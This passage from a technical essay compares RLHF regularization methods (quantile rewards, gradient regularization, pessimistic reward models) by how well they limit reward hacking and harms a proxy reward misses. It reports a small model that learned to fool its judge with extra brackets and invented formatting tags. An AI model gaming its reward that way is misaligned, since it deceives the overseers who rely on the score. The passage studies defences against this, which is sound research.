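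Other evidence that chi-squared helps with language models is weak. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the chi-squared method from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and used it to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. A judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 40.2% for PPO with a KL penalty. Neither comparison measured rare harms, where chi-squared should help most.

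### Ranking outputs instead of scoring them

Another way to get closer to a quantilizer is to keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, score each output by its rank among the reference's outputs for the same prompt:

$$r_q(y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(y')\le r(y)\big]$$

An output's *quantile reward* is the fraction of the reference's outputs that it beats, so an output that beats 90% of them gets a reward of 0.9. If ties are negligible, the quantile rewards of the reference's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however their original rewards were distributed.

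Their purpose was computational. Training directly toward the KL optimum requires Z, the reference's average of e^(r/β). If rewards are normally distributed and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With quantile rewards, it has an exact formula:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

The formula also yields a safety bound. The derivation is original here, not a published result. No quantile reward exceeds 1, so the optimum multiplies an output's probability by at most

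$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\;\le\;\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}=\frac{1}{\beta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the maximum ratio is 10.0005, compared with the general limit of about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 1. The optimum therefore has almost exactly the cost bound of a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The bound still holds when outputs tie, because ties can only raise the ranks of the tied outputs, which increases Z.

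Like a quantilizer, the method ignores the gaps between scores. Suppose the reference produces an exploit once in a million times, and the exploit scores 1,000 points more than any other output. The optimal policy for the original reward may produce it nearly every time. With the quantile reward, the exploit scores only a millionth of a point more than the next-best output, and its probability can't rise above about 10 in a million.

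Matrenok and colleagues observe that the optimum approximates best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. This points to the same conclusion, since best-of-11, which corresponds to β = 0.1, has a maximum ratio of at most 11.

Ranking also limits what the policy can learn. If the best solutions make up one in 1,000 of the reference's outputs, the optimum with β = 0.1 produces them at most 1% of the time. The policy learns even less from pass/fail rewards. If the reference passes once in 1,000 attempts, failures get a quantile reward of 0.999 and passes get 1, so the optimum makes passing outputs only about 1% likelier than under the reference. The method suits tasks in which many outputs are acceptable and some are better, but it does little for problems that the reference almost never solves.

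The network is trained by regression to match a target for the log of the ratio for each output in the training data. At β = 0.1, the top-ranked output should become 10 times likelier, one at the 77th percentile should stay about the same, and the median output should become about 15 times less likely. Matrenok and colleagues estimated ranks from only 1 to 20 reference outputs per prompt. Even a badly estimated rank can't exceed 1, so no target exceeds the cap. But the network can miss its targets, and the regression doesn't directly control outputs that are missing from the training data. The bound therefore holds for the optimum, but a trained model is only likely to satisfy it.

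Ranking the rewards did not hurt performance on ordinary measures. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and kept the best. When they started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on quantile rewards gave a length-corrected win rate of 50.6% on a chat benchmark, compared with 47.7% for direct preference optimization, which aims at a KL-penalized optimum without a rank transformation. On programming problems, the model trained on quantile rewards passed 32.7% of tests and the one trained with direct preference optimization passed 30.2%, up from 20.9% before training.

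Most of the best models used weak penalties, and at the lowest β, 0.003, the maximum ratio is 333, compared with 10 at β = 0.1. The ratios also multiply if each round uses the previous model as its reference, so six rounds at β = 0.1 could make an output a million times as likely.

At its optimum, the method limits the harms that the reward misses, and designers can calculate the limit directly from β. It depends on a safe reference in the same way a quantilizer does.

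### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues drop the distance altogether. Their *gradient regularization* maximizes

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2$$

where J is the average proxy reward, φ stands for the network's parameters, and here γ is the strength of the regularization. The gradient is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot, so the extra term steers training toward flat regions.

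The argument is that errors in a proxy reward often form sharp peaks. For example, a judge may score a wrong answer highly when it contains one odd piece of formatting and poorly when it doesn't. If true utility changes smoothly between similar answers, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error. The proof assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed around an average, and that there is a meaningful distance between outputs. Language models don't directly satisfy either assumption, so the case for using the method on them is mainly experimental.

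The table shows Qwen 2.5 models' win rates against reference answers for instruction following and their accuracy on test problems for grade-school mathematics. For mathematics, the reward came either from fixed rules or from a small judge model that sees the correct answer.

| Task and model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
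| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The gradient grew as the hacking began, so developers might be able to use it as a warning sign. The method beat a tuned KL penalty in every row of the results table and added little computing time, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the network. This is good evidence that limiting distance is not the best way to prevent common kinds of hacking, at least in small models.

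Gradient regularization, however, doesn't bound harms that the reward misses, because leaving a harm out of the reward doesn't create a sharp peak. In the factory example, a proxy that counts only output could be high and flat across many ways of running the plant without safety systems. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favor regions where the proxy is flat but wrong, although they saw no such case. The method doesn't require a safe reference, but it also doesn't let designers benefit from having one.

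### Making the reward model pessimistic

Xu and colleagues try to repair the reward model before training the policy. They fine-tune it to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]+w\cdot(\text{prediction loss})$$

where the prediction loss measures how badly the model explains the human preference data, and w is its weight. At each step, the current reward model picks the best of n sampled outputs, and training then lowers the scores of those winners relative to the reference's outputs. The prediction loss resists this wherever human comparisons support a high score. What remains is a cautious estimate, which gives high scores mainly to outputs that the data show to be good.

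They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. Win rates are against human-written summaries.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence, in nats | Win rate without it | Divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic model, the KL penalty was unnecessary and even harmful. The best result without it was only 0.6 points above the ordinary KL baseline, too little to show an improvement in quality. More importantly, a policy 114 nats from its reference wrote summaries about as good as a policy 9 nats away. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8%.

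Xu and colleagues also prove that a policy selected with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover, with a gap that shrinks as the data grow. The proof assumes that the reward model could represent the true reward and that the labelers' choices reflect it. It also applies only to best-of-n policies. Xu and colleagues used n = 64 in fine-tuning, and best-of-64 is at most about 3.2 nats from its reference, so the theorem doesn't extend to the policy at 114 nats.

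Pessimism can reduce some harms that an ordinary reward model would miss, because unfamiliar outputs tend to lose their high scores. It is unreliable against harms that labelers fail to notice, because a harmful output that they consistently prefer keeps its high score. The fine-tuning also targets only outputs that appear among 64 samples, while a policy trained without a penalty can find much rarer ones.

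The method uses a reference policy to generate candidates and set a baseline, but that policy doesn't have to be safe. The method relies instead on preference data that cover good behavior and expose bad behavior. People can supply such data for summaries by reading them. But if an action's damage appears much later, or nobody has yet taken the action, the comparisons would have to come from people who already know which dangers to look for, and the quantilizer was meant for designers who lack that knowledge.
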